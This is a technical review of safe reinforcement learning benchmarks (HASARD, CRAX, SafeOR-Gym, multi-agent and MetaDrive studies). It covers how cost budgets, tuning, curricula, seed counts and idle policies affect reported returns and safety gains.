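With a cost budget of 25, a robot that sees the hazards goes straight on every clear crossing and on half of the others. A robot that can't see them has to treat all crossings alike, so it can go straight on only 50 of the 100. It has to incur a cost of 25 to earn the 75 points that the first robot can earn at zero cost.

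A forward-facing camera misses information the agent needs to avoid hazards. It doesn't show hazards behind or beside the robot. A danger zone on the floor can also leave the camera's view as the robot drives onto it, so the agent incurs a cost while the image shows clear ground. A single image doesn't show speed either, so the agent can't tell from it whether there is time to stop.

The outside view may have done worse because its images lack fine detail. Hidden objects can't explain the result, since that camera shows more of the arena. If the image covers 3 units across, each pixel covers about 0.05 units, and a robot moving at 1 unit per second shifts by only a sixth of a pixel per step. The agent would then have trouble judging its speed, or whether it had just crossed a boundary, even from two consecutive images. HASARD's depth and segmentation images are one way to test how much of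 a loss comes from perception.

Part of the difficulty may come from the training set-up, in which the networks that estimate future reward and cost received the same images as the policy. These networks are only needed during training, so they could receive the full list of numbers while the policy sees only the image. CRAX supports this arrangement, but the published experiment did not use it. Tomilin and colleagues call safe learning from pixels largely unsolved, based on tests of PPO and three similar methods. They did not test world models such as SafeDreamer, which in 2023 had kept costs low with camera input on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

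### Industrial planning problems

SafeOR-Gym replaces robots with problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight methods on nine problems. Five of the methods learn only from fresh episodes: CPO, CRPO, P3O, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian. The others also reuse older data: DDPG-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with PID control. At least one method solved five of the nine problems reasonably well, that is, within 35% of the optimum at a cost below 25:

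| Problem | What the agent decides | Solved reasonably well |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | How much to reorder along 11 supply routes | Yes |
| Maintenance | When to run and repair three compressors | Yes |
| Unit commitment | Which of five generators to run each hour | Yes |
| Grid storage | Generator output and battery use on a small grid | Yes |
| Grid expansion | Where to build generators in five regions | Yes |
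| Blending | How to mix two inputs in four blenders | No |
| Resource task network | Batch sizes for three tasks that need shared machines | No |
| State task network | Batch sizes for each task and machine | No |
| Air separation | Hourly output of three liquid gases for a week | No |

Some of the successes were narrow. On the inventory problem, only CRPO qualified, with a return 33% below the optimum. CPO did not qualify because its return was 35.2% below. On the maintenance problem without random failures, only TRPO-Lagrangian kept its cost under 25, at 19.9.

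The unsolved problems are not especially large. The blending problem has only six time steps, yet the five methods that use fresh data had returns near zero and still had costs between 180 and 270. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 524 but a cost of about 33,600. On both task networks, every method had a cost between 71 and 84. On air separation, the lowest cost was 11,748.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these failures to the structure of the problems. In the resource task network, for example, each task has a minimum batch size. If the minimum is 10 and an earlier decision leaves material for only 9.9, the environment cancels the batch, and the missing product may lead to a penalty several steps later. The learning algorithms improve a policy through small adjustments, which work poorly when a tiny change can cancel a whole batch.

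A budget of 25 also means something different in each problem. In the maintenance problem, the cost of interrupting a repair grows exponentially with the number of days left. With a weight of 1, an interruption four days early costs $e^4$, or about 55, more than twice the budget. In the task networks, the environment corrects impossible actions before carrying them out and adds a cost based on the size of the correction, so some of the cost reflects impossible requests rather than anything that went wrong in the plant.

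A total cost can also hide one violation replacing another. On the blending problem, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to keep stocks within their limits while increasingly breaking the rule against filling and emptying a blender at once. This shift is visible in the separate counts for each constraint, which Ramanujam and colleagues publish for all nine problems.

In grid expansion, an agent can raise its return substantially by ignoring a constraint. The return is the negative of what the agent spends on building. DDPG-Lagrangian had by far the highest return, at −19, compared with −298 for CRPO. But DDPG-Lagrangian's constraint cost was 689,140, presumably because it built very little and left demand unmet, while CRPO's was zero.

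#### A power grid with and without a network

Unit commitment comes in two versions, which makes it useful for the question of whether results carry over to more complex environments. Both have five generators and last 24 hours. In the simpler version, all generators feed a single connection point, or bus. The other spreads them over four buses joined by five power lines, so the agent also has to respect the limits of the lines:

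| Method | Return, one bus | Cost, one bus | Return, four buses | Cost, four buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −218,334 | 9.2 | −553,465 | 4.2 |
| FOCOPS | −220,312 | 0 | −589,754 | 0 |
| CPO | −236,553 | 5.6 | −319,469 | 0 |
| CRPO | −236,989 | 8.6 | −313,897 | 0 |

All four methods stayed within the budget in both versions, but their ranking by return changed. TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS led on the single bus. With four buses, their operating expenses rose to more than two and a half times as much, while those of CPO and CRPO rose by about a third. Some of the increase may be unavoidable because the two versions are different problems, but that can't explain why the order changed.

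Adding randomness had a smaller effect on most methods. When Ramanujam and colleagues added random machine failures to the maintenance problem, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rose from 19.9 to 21.4 and CPO's fell from 29.6 to 7.9, but CRPO's rose from 25.6 to 103.2.

#### Gaps between training and evaluation

Several methods performed differently in evaluation than at the end of training. Ramanujam and colleagues call a gap significant when return or cost differs by more than 100 and by more than 30%. P3O had a significant gap in cost on four of the nine problems, and FOCOPS did on two. On air separation, CPO, CRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and DDPG-Lagrangian all had significant gaps in cost.

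A gap can also be favourable, with a lower cost in evaluation than in training. P3O's evaluation cost on the inventory problem was zero, so its training cost must have been above 100. The threshold is too coarse to check safety against a budget of 25. A method with a cost of 10 in training and 105 in evaluation would not be flagged, even though its evaluation cost is more than four times the budget.

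Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that methods that reuse old data estimate cost from behaviour that no longer matches the current policy, and that P3O's penalty adapts too slowly. Another possible cause is that evaluation removes the policy's randomness. A policy that meets the budget only by mixing actions at random may exceed it when it always picks the most typical action. This explanation would fit the scores in the deterministic environments, which hardly varied between evaluation episodes.

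#### A simple rule on the inventory problem

On the inventory problem, the best learned policy earned 7,599, well below the solver's optimum of 11,266. Ramanujam and colleagues also tried an old rule of thumb that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It closed much of the gap, earning 10,949, only 2.8% below the optimum. They report only the rule's reward, so its constraint violations would be worth checking too. Such a rule is easy to test and would be a sensible baseline wherever industry already uses one.

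### Several agents at once

In multi-agent tasks, each agent also has to avoid the others, which are learning and moving at the same time. In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated particles to reach targets or hold a formation without collisions. They also divided the joints of simulated robots among several agents and placed walls in the robots' way.

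Their method, EPI, looks for the lowest task penalty that is possible without a violation. The task penalty might be the distance to a target, added up over time. For a starting state $x$ and a trial value $z$, they define

$$V(x,z) = \min_{\pi}\,\max\Bigl\{\max_{t}\, c(x_t),\;\; L(\pi) - z\Bigr\}$$

where $c$ is above zero when the agents violate the constraint, and $L(\pi)$ is the total task penalty under the joint policy $\pi$. The smallest $z$ for which $V$ is at most zero is the best safe result. Suppose that one route has a penalty of 12 but hits an obstacle, and another has a penalty of 15 and is safe. With $z = 13$, neither route works, because the first violates the constraint and the second exceeds $z$ by 2. At $z = 15$, the safe route works. The definition replaces a sudden jump in value at the edge of the safe region with a continuous function, which a neural network can learn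 more easily.

Wang and colleagues measure the violation rate as the share of 100 test episodes with any safety penalty. This is stricter than counting episodes over a budget of 25, and it counts a brief touch as much as a long collision. Their reward curves include the safety penalty, so they are not directly comparable with the returns in other benchmarks. A team with a task penalty of 40 and a collision penalty of 10 gets the same score as a team with a task penalty of 50 and no collisions. Separate plots of task penalty against violations avoid this problem. In those plots, EPI had nearly the lowest values of both in every scenario, compared with five other methods.

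Some other methods gave up performance for safety. In the formation task, agents trained with MACPO, a multi-agent method related to CPO, tended to stay too far from the obstacles and retreat towards the corners. The choice of $z$ in EPI also involves a tradeoff between safety and performance. In two tasks, setting $z$ above the computed value reduced violations but increased the task penalty, while setting it lower caused many more violations and improved performance only slightly.

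The experiments don't isolate the effect of adding agents or obstacles. The particle tasks have two or three learning agents and at most two obstacles or walls, and the goal changes along with the number of agents and obstacles. The simulated Half Cheetah comes closer to a controlled test, because two, three or six agents control the same body. But Wang and colleagues don't analyse how violations change with the number of agents, and six agents that share one body can't crash into each other as six vehicles could.

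Their violation rate would probably rise with team size even if each agent behaved just as carefully. Suppose that every pair of agents, and every agent and obstacle, has an independent 1% chance of colliding during an episode:

| Agents | Obstacles | Pairs that can collide | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 62% |

Real collisions are not independent, and crowding would probably make each one more likely. Anyone comparing teams of different sizes should therefore report collisions per agent or per pair as well as the share of episodes with a violation.

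Wang and colleagues varied random disturbances separately, on three particle tasks. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to the agents' movement barely changed the task penalty or the violations. At variances of 0.5 and 1.0, performance was clearly worse, and some policies failed. EPI has no explicit way to account for uncertainty, and the errors built up over an episode.

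## Finding out why return fell

PPOLag earned a return of 34.3 on CRAX's Point Goal at Level 1 but only 7.0 at Level 3, and it stayed within the cost budget of 25 at both levels. A drop like this has three possible causes. The budget may rule out the behaviour that earns high return, so that no policy within it earns much more. The task may be harder for any learner, even one that ignores cost. Or a good safe policy may exist that the method failed to find, which is the only case where a better algorithm can help.

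### Three causes and a test for each

Let $U$ be the best return that any policy could earn at a given level, $S$ the best return within budget, and $R$ what the method earned. The gap between the best possible return at Level 1 and the method's return at Level 3 is then

$$U_1 - R_3 = \underbrace{(U_1 - U_3)}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{(U_3 - S_3)}_{\text{constraint}} + \underbrace{(S_3 - R_3)}_{\text{method}}$$

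Suppose a busier factory floor lowers the delivery robot's best return from 30 to 24, the best return within budget there is 18, and the trained robot earns 10. Of the 20 points lost, 6 come from the task, 6 from the constraint and 8 from the method. In a real benchmark nobody knows $U$ or $S$, so researchers have to narrow them down by experiment:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
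|---|---|---|
| Safety rules out the profitable behaviour | Look for any policy within budget that earns more, then retrain with a looser budget | No better safe policy turns up, and return rises with the budget |
| The task is harder for any learner | Train well-tuned unconstrained learners at both levels | Their returns fall too |
| The method misses a good safe policy | Keep the task and budget fixed, and change the settings, the training order or the method | Return rises and cost stays within budget |

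If another algorithm, a person or a hand-written rule achieves a higher return while staying safe, the constraint did not force return to fall as far as it did. Failing to find such a policy proves little without an upper limit on safe return. For example, the solver's optimum provides that limit in SafeOR-Gym, and the geometry provides it in Point Circle, where the orbit with the highest reward lies outside the boundary.

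A curve of return against cost helps to show how much of the fall in return is due to the constraint. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the Lagrange multiplier governs the trade-off between return and cost. One way to draw the curve is therefore to train one method with several fixed multipliers. Because the points come from trained policies, their returns can be lower than the best a safe policy could achieve.

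An unconstrained learner's return also falls when a task becomes harder to learn, even if the best possible return does not. Such a fall therefore shows that the difficulty isn't specific to the constraint, but not that high returns are impossible.

### Point Goal at Level 3

The CRAX results of Tomilin and colleagues include a better safe policy for Point Goal:

| Method | Return, Level 1 | Return, Level 3 | Cost, Level 3 |
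|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 14.8 | 87.5 |
| PPOLag | 34.3 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 52.7 | 191.0 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 63.6 | 26.6 |

P3O earned eight times PPOLag's return within the same budget, so at least 49 points of PPOLag's shortfall come from the method rather than the budget. PPOLag also left a quarter of the budget unused.

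PPO's return fell by 30% between the levels, but FOCOPS's rose by 71%, so the higher level evidently offers more reward to an agent that can collect it. PPO must have missed much of that reward too. The best return without a constraint can't be lower than the best return with one, so the best unconstrained return here is at least 63.6, and PPO fell short of it by at least 38 points.

Oddly, though, the methods split into two groups after Level 1. All eight earned between 27 and 37 at Level 1, but at Level 3, PPOSauté, P3O and FOCOPS earned more than 50 while the other five earned less than 26. The same two groups appear at Level 2. PPOSauté had practically the same cost as PPO but twice its return, so avoiding hazards can't explain the difference. PPO and the other low scorers may have settled on a poor policy early in training. Or the two groups may have run on slightly different versions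 of the task, in which case P3O's 56.0 couldn't be compared with PPOLag's 7.0. The CRAX paper doesn't discuss the split, and rerunning PPO and P3O from the same code would be an easy check.

Even within the low group, CRPO earned a return of 12.1 at a cost only 0.9 over the budget, so PPOLag probably missed some return it could have earned safely either way. At Level 1, the constraint itself seems to reduce return very little. In one plotted episode, PPO went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

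### Normalised return without a ceiling

When PPO does this badly, dividing by its return gives misleading scores. P3O's normalised return on Point Goal at Level 3 is 2.18. Its average over all eight CRAX tasks at that level is 0.55, but only 0.32 without Point Goal. Much of P3O's apparent ability to keep its return on hard tasks therefore comes from this one task.

The same division makes PPOLag's losses look smaller than they were. An alternative is to divide by the best return that any method has reached at that level, safe or not:

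| PPOLag on Point Goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return divided by PPO's return | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Return divided by the best known return | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The best known return changes whenever someone trains a better agent, so papers that normalize by it should also publish the raw returns. It is still only a lower bound on the highest possible return, but dividing by it means no method in the comparison can score above 1.

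Unconstrained learners sometimes fail to learn a task at all. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a constrained method with unconstrained SAC on several robot tasks, but omits SAC from the task where a robot arm plays air hockey, because SAC could not learn it without information about the constraints. Knowing which movements are forbidden can make it easier to find a good policy. On some of the other tasks, the best policy was already safe, so a constraint could reduce return only slightly or not at all.

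### Tuning the learner

Changing a method's settings is the most direct way to find out whether it missed a good safe policy, since the task and the budget stay exactly the same. Tomilin and colleagues did this on three CRAX tasks at Level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps per setting. The setting that mattered most on Point Push was PPO's clip, which limits how far one update can usefully change the policy. The table gives return, with cost in brackets:

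| Point Push, Level 1 | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPOPID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

PPOLag's return more than tripled within the same budget. All three methods earned more than unconstrained PPO with its default settings, which had reached a return of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7 after 500 million steps. How much the safety constraint lowers return on this task is still unknown, because the sweep did not include PPO, and a smaller clip might help PPO just as much. The default results alone would suggest that the constraint lowers return by more than half.

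It isn't clear why such a small change helps so much. The smaller steps may stop the robot from settling on a habit before it has learned to push the block. Raising the entropy coefficient, which rewards the policy for staying random, from 0.005 to 0.02 had a similar effect, bringing the three methods' returns to between 70 and 75. Setting it to zero left them below 10. However, doubling the learning rate also raised returns, to between 51 and 60, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation.

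On Reacher Reach, the smaller clip raised PPOLag's return from 38.0 to 108.7 and P3O's from 28.9 to 116.4. It also lowered P3O's cost from 32.2 to 22.1, so the default setting had harmed both P3O's safety and its return. On Point Goal at Level 1, PPOLag's return rose by only about 3 points.

The safety settings mattered less for most methods. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe learning algorithms, a large starting multiplier or a large learning rate for it can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to violations. In CRAX, increasing that learning rate tenfold lowered PPOLag's return on Point Push from 32.1 to 23.7, a much smaller change than the clip caused.

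Return is far more sensitive to the weight of a fixed penalty. In a HASARD test by Tomilin and colleagues, PPOCost earned a return of 16.4 on Armament Burden at Level 1 with a weight of 0.1 on cost, but 0.13 with a weight of 1. Both policies kept cost far below the budget of 50. In the main HASARD experiments, PPOCost earned 5.5 with the same weight of 1, so return also varies for reasons other than the weight.

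Tuning can also reverse a ranking. FOCOPS led on Point Push with default settings, but the three PPO-based methods overtook it once their clip was set to 0.1. FOCOPS doesn't use this clip, and its own best setting in the sweep gave 71.2. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that an algorithm's performance often depends mostly on such settings and not on its mathematical properties. He gives the example of SimPLe, whose developers reported that it was better than Rainbow at learning Atari games from little data. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow and found it significantly stronger. Castro recommends tuning algorithms on one set of tasks, comparing them on another, and looking at each task separately.

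By that standard, the CRAX sweep shows that good safe policies existed at Level 1, but it doesn't provide a fair new ranking. It also doesn't show how much of PPOLag's loss at Level 3 a smaller clip would recover, because the sweep covered only Level 1. HASARD already used a clip of 0.1, so something else must explain its low returns.

### A better method on the same tasks

Some of the low returns on HASARD came from the methods used. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a new method, PPO-SDLA, on all six tasks at all three levels. It met the budget in all 18 cases and always had the highest return among the methods that met it.

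PPO-SDLA calculates a fresh multiplier from each batch of episodes. It adds the batch's average cost, $\hat{c}$, to a second average, $\hat{m}$, that gives more weight to episodes with high return after the penalty for cost. Unless it reaches its lower or upper limit, the multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\bigl(\hat{c} + \hat{m}(\lambda) - d\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\beta$ is 0.1. If every episode costs 15 and the budget is 25, both averages are 15 and the multiplier is 0.5, although the policy is still within budget. PPOLag's multiplier would be falling at that point. When all episodes cost the same, PPO-SDLA starts to penalise cost at half the budget.

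At Level 3, its gains over PPOPID, the strongest of the original methods, were very uneven:

| Return, Level 3 | PPOPID | PPO-SDLA | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 2.8 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Volcanic Venture | 25.8 | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| Remedy Rush | 13.5 | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 14.5 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| Precipice Plunge | 54.0 | 95.0 | 104.6 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 20.5 | 20.8 | 37.1 |

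On Remedy Rush and Precipice Plunge, PPOPID clearly missed much better safe policies. On Armament Burden and Detonator's Dilemma, the new method hardly improved on PPOPID, but a human player got a far higher return within the same budget, so the constraint doesn't explain the lost return there either. A better multiplier may not help an agent discover the slower strategies that the player used.

At Level 1 of Armament Burden, PPO-SDLA had a return of 19.5 and a cost of 12.8. Its return was twice that of unconstrained PPO and slightly higher than the human player's 18.6. Yu and colleagues compared their runs with archived runs of the older methods, so part of the improvement may come from differences in set-up.

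### Training on easier levels first

A curriculum starts an agent on easy versions of a task and moves it to harder ones. If this raises the final return within the same safety budget, the agent trained directly on the hard version had missed a better safe policy. Both agents must receive the same total amount of training, or the extra training alone could explain the gain.

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level in turn and compared it with 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. The last column shows PPOPID's result from the main experiments, which had 500 million steps. Costs are in brackets, and the budget is 5:

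| Level 3 return | Direct, 300 million | Curriculum, 300 million | Direct, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | 6.65 (3.89) | 18.82 (4.90) | 13.51 (5.14) |
| Collateral Damage | 11.46 (5.29) | 15.32 (5.22) | 14.51 (4.97) |

The curriculum nearly tripled the return on Remedy Rush and raised it by a third on Collateral Damage. It also beat direct training with 500 million steps on both tasks, though only narrowly on Collateral Damage. On Remedy Rush, the directly trained agent left more of its budget unused, which fits the HASARD paper's explanation that a curriculum prevents overly cautious behaviour.

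Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID's return differed greatly between levels, so gains on other tasks may be smaller. They also didn't train unconstrained PPO with the same curriculum. If PPO gained as much, the obstacle would be that the hard level is difficult for any learner, not caution caused by the constraint.

CRAX has a similar experiment on four tasks at Level 3, with training split equally between the levels. It also tests transfer from unconstrained PPO, the approach that helped on Walker Pathway, with half of the steps for each stage:

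| Task | Curriculum | Transfer from PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach | Gain for all methods except PPOPID | All methods except FOCOPS exceeded the budget |
| Walker Pathway | Gain | Gain |
| Humanoid Height | Gain | No gain |

The curriculum produced no gain on Point Goal, yet P3O's result suggests that PPOLag's return of 7.0 is not close to the best possible. Failing to find a better policy is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

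Transfer probably works when the unconstrained policy contains a skill that the safe policy also needs. For example, a walker has to balance whether or not it avoids hazards. But a robot arm that has learned to sweep through hazards has to unlearn its main behavior, and most methods failed to do this in the remaining training steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) tests a related idea with fixed penalties. The agent first learns from the task reward alone, then from the task reward and the penalties together. This kept agents from getting stuck on policies that satisfied the constraints without solving the task, and it helped more as the weight on the constraints increased. On some tasks, learning failed with or without it. Because the agent ignores safety throughout the first phase, the method is acceptable only in a simulator.

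### Making the task easier to see

Agents in HASARD learn from images, so they may lose return because they misjudge what they see. Tomilin and colleagues tested this in two ways at Level 2. In Armament Burden, they replaced the image with a segmented version, in which every type of object has its own fixed colour. In Precipice Plunge, they added a depth channel that gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

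| Test | Learner | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, Armament Burden | PPOPID (constrained) | +21%, at similar cost |
| Depth, Precipice Plunge | PPO (unconstrained) | +34% |

The depth test used PPO, which ignores cost, so it shows that judging distance is hard for an ordinary learner but not how much return a safe agent loses for the same reason. The segmentation test shows that PPOPID could get a higher return within the cost budget, but without a matching PPO run, we can't tell whether poor perception hurts a constrained agent more than an unconstrained one. Running both types of agent with and without the visual aid, for a total of four runs per task, would answer this.

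Perception also explains only a small part of the gap between PPOPID and the human player. A 21% gain would raise PPOPID's usual return from 5.5 to about 6.7, while the human player earned 16.9 and PPO-SDLA earned 14.2 from ordinary images.

The choice of controls had a larger effect. With Doom's full set of 864 button combinations and two continuous aiming controls, PPOLag still kept to its budgets at Level 1, but its return fell from 29.1 to 14.0 on Collateral Damage and from 147 to 41 on Precipice Plunge. The full controls allow nearly everything the simplified ones do and more, so the best safe return should be at least about as high. PPOLag's return must therefore have fallen because it is harder to learn with so many actions, though PPO might well have struggled too.

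## Checking that a safety gain is real

A method can have fewer reported safety violations even if its robot is no better at handling hazards. The robot may avoid collisions by never moving, or the method's few training runs may have happened to go well.

### Policies that do very little

On CRAX's Spider Lift at Level 3, five constrained methods count as safe but earn returns of 0.1 or less, probably because their spiders fell over almost at once. The reward includes a bonus for every step the spider stays upright, so a spider that stood still would have collected it for the whole 500-step episode. A return near zero fits a very short episode better. Average episode lengths would settle the question, but Tomilin and colleagues don't report them.

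Such policies raise a method's share of safe tasks. A simple screen is to require a minimum return as well. The table applies it to the published Level 3 results, using unconstrained PPO's return as the reference:

| Method | Tasks within budget (of 8) | Also at least 10% of PPO's return | Also at least 25% of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| PPOPID | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 3 | 3 |
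| P3O | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 | 1 |

FOCOPS loses the most because it barely moved on the four walking and running tasks. The floor is arbitrary, and a low return is sometimes the best any safe policy can achieve, as may be the case for a spider with four restricted feet. A policy that fails the screen needs a closer look, ideally at recorded episodes, before anyone calls it safe or dismisses it.

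Early termination can lower total cost in any task where a fall or crash ends the episode. Suppose a walker acts unsafely on one step in ten. Its cost is 100 over 1,000 steps, but only 20 if it falls after 200 steps, which is within a budget of 25. Its cost per step is 0.1 in both cases. EMCC, which Eckel and colleagues propose, is also harder to lower by falling, because it divides the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. Four unsafe steps in a row give a ratio of 0.2 in a 20-step episode and 0.004 in a 1,000-step one. Neither measure detects an agent that stands still in a safe spot.

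Several measures of progress help to expose inactive policies:

| Measure | Problem it reveals | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return without bonuses added for training | The agent earns nothing from the task | Idling, if crashes make other agents' returns negative |
| Goals or route stages completed | The agent moves without achieving anything | Differences between agents that complete none |
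| Path length | The agent stands still | Driving in circles |
| Net progress towards the current goal | The agent drives in circles | Useful detours that first lead away from the goal |
| Episode length | The agent falls or crashes early | Standing still |
| Share of episodes with no cost and little return | Idle episodes hidden in an average | Slow driving with occasional collisions |

Tetteh and Fleming use all of these except episode length in their September 2026 study of simulated driving.

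### How many seeds a comparison needs

Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight methods with 20 seeds on every Level 1 task, then calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. On average across methods, tasks, return and cost, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. For a mean return of 50, the interval would run from 5 to 95 with two seeds, 30 to 70 with three, and 39 to 61 with five. Even with five seeds, a method with a mean return of 60 would be hard to distinguish from one with a mean return of 50.

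The textbook interval for a mean explains why the first few seeds help so much:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean over $n$ seeds, $s$ is the standard deviation across those seeds, and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for estimating $s$ from so few runs. The factor is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. For the same $s$, the half-width is therefore about $9s$, $2.5s$, $1.2s$ and $0.7s$ respectively.

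The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. In some runs on the hardest tasks, the agent never learns anything useful, so the interval stays wide even with 20 seeds. When runs split into successes and failures, the individual results are more informative than the mean.

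Three runs with different seeds can also give similar results by luck. This happened on Reacher Reach and Point Push, where the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. A reader who saw only the three-seed result could not have known this. CRAX's tuning experiments used three seeds on these tasks. With default settings and 500 million steps, P3O's return on Reacher Reach was 31.4 in the tuning experiment but 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds. Luck may not be the only reason for the difference, since the other methods also scored higher in the main comparison.

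Three seeds per method are also too few for an exact significance test. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if all three of one method's runs beat all three of the other's.

### A claimed gain in simulated traffic

The September study is a good example because Tetteh and Fleming published results for every seed and ran many of the necessary checks themselves. They trained cars in the traffic simulator MetaDrive with PPO-Lagrangian. A second version used signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Every fourth step, CLIP compared an overhead view with four descriptions of good driving and four of danger.

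The good-driving score added a bonus of at most 0.1 per step to the reward. A confidence weight was supposed to shrink the bonus when the two groups of descriptions fitted the image about equally well. The Lagrange multiplier update used the average danger score. The driving policy received no images as input, only 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings.

All policies trained for 1 million steps with a budget of 25, then drove 50 test episodes each. The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes with a cost above 100:

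| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map size, in road blocks | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Traffic density | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Seeds per method | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Catastrophe rate, PPO-Lagrangian | 14.0% | 26.0% | 31.6% |
| Catastrophe rate, with CLIP | 32.7% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Difference, in percentage points | +18.7 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
| 95% interval of the difference | 5.3 to 35.3 | −8.8 to 14.0 | −21.8 to −3.2 |
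| Return, PPO-Lagrangian | −307 | −794 | −653 |
| Return, with CLIP | −845 | −543 | −468 |

The returns exclude the CLIP bonus. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing results and recalculates the difference. They resampled whole training runs rather than episodes, which is the right choice because 50 episodes run with the same policy reflect the same learned behavior and are not independent tests.

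On Medium, the bootstrap interval includes zero, so the study detected no change. On Easy, the interval excludes zero, but three seeds are too few for a reliable bootstrap. An exact test on the published results for the six Easy runs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.10. The gain on Hard has the best support because the catastrophe rate was lower on nine of ten matching seeds.

Even so, none of the 20 policies on Hard met the budget. The best had an average cost of 27.1, and the averages over all seeds were 149.8 for PPO-Lagrangian and 105.1 with CLIP. At most, CLIP made very unsafe policies somewhat less unsafe. A matching test on Bullet-Safety-Gym's car task also showed no detectable change, with catastrophe rates of 13.2% and 12.7%.

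#### Repeat runs

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally trained the CLIP version twice with the same settings, because a change to the confidence weight intended for the second set of runs never took effect in MetaDrive. On Hard, the second set had a catastrophe rate of 27.6% over five seeds, 8.2 points higher than the first. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 31.6%, so the second set alone would show a gain of only 4 points. Pooling the episodes of both sets gives a rate of 22.1%, a gain of 9.5 points.

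On the four seeds that appear in both sets, the CLIP version's catastrophe rate was 23.0% in the first set and 34.5% in the second, with the same settings. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 30.5%, so the CLIP version was better the first time and worse the second. MetaDrive can draw new traffic at every reset independently of the scenario seed, which may be one reason why a seed does not reproduce a run.

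Other runs support the gain. Tetteh and Fleming also trained with two other sets of descriptions, using ten seeds each on Hard, and got catastrophe rates of 22.2% and 20.4%. All four sets of CLIP runs had lower rates than PPO-Lagrangian's 31.6%. However, every comparison uses the same ten PPO-Lagrangian runs, one of which had a catastrophe rate of 60%. Dropping that seed from both groups reduces the original gain from 12.2 to 8.9 points. Some reduction on Hard seems likely, but it is probably smaller than 12.2 points.

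#### Idle cars

On Hard, 28.6% of the CLIP version's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Without those episodes, the catastrophe rates are 27.2% and 33.3%, and the gap shrinks from 12.2 to 6.2 points. This correction is rough because it selects episodes by their outcome, and some of the excluded episodes may contain careful driving. It still suggests that about half of the gain could come from cars that did very little.

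The higher return on Hard does not rule this out. Across all 36 MetaDrive policies in the main comparison, average return and average cost correlated at −0.995, so return was practically a second measure of crashes. A parked car would have a return near zero, far above either method's average.

The bonus may have encouraged idling. In sample videos from Hard, the confidence weight was typically between 0.90 and 0.98, so the car received nearly the full bonus almost regardless of what it did. If arriving at the destination ends an episode, a bonus at every step rewards the car for taking longer to get there. Tetteh and Fleming did not test the bonus separately from the confidence weight, and they do not identify the cause of the reduction.

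#### Map size and traffic together

The difference between the methods goes from +18.7 to +2.0 to −12.2 points as the environments get larger and busier. Map size and traffic density rise together, so the study can't show which of them makes the method look more useful, or whether either does. Testing both methods on a seven-block map with light traffic and a three-block map with dense traffic would help a lot.

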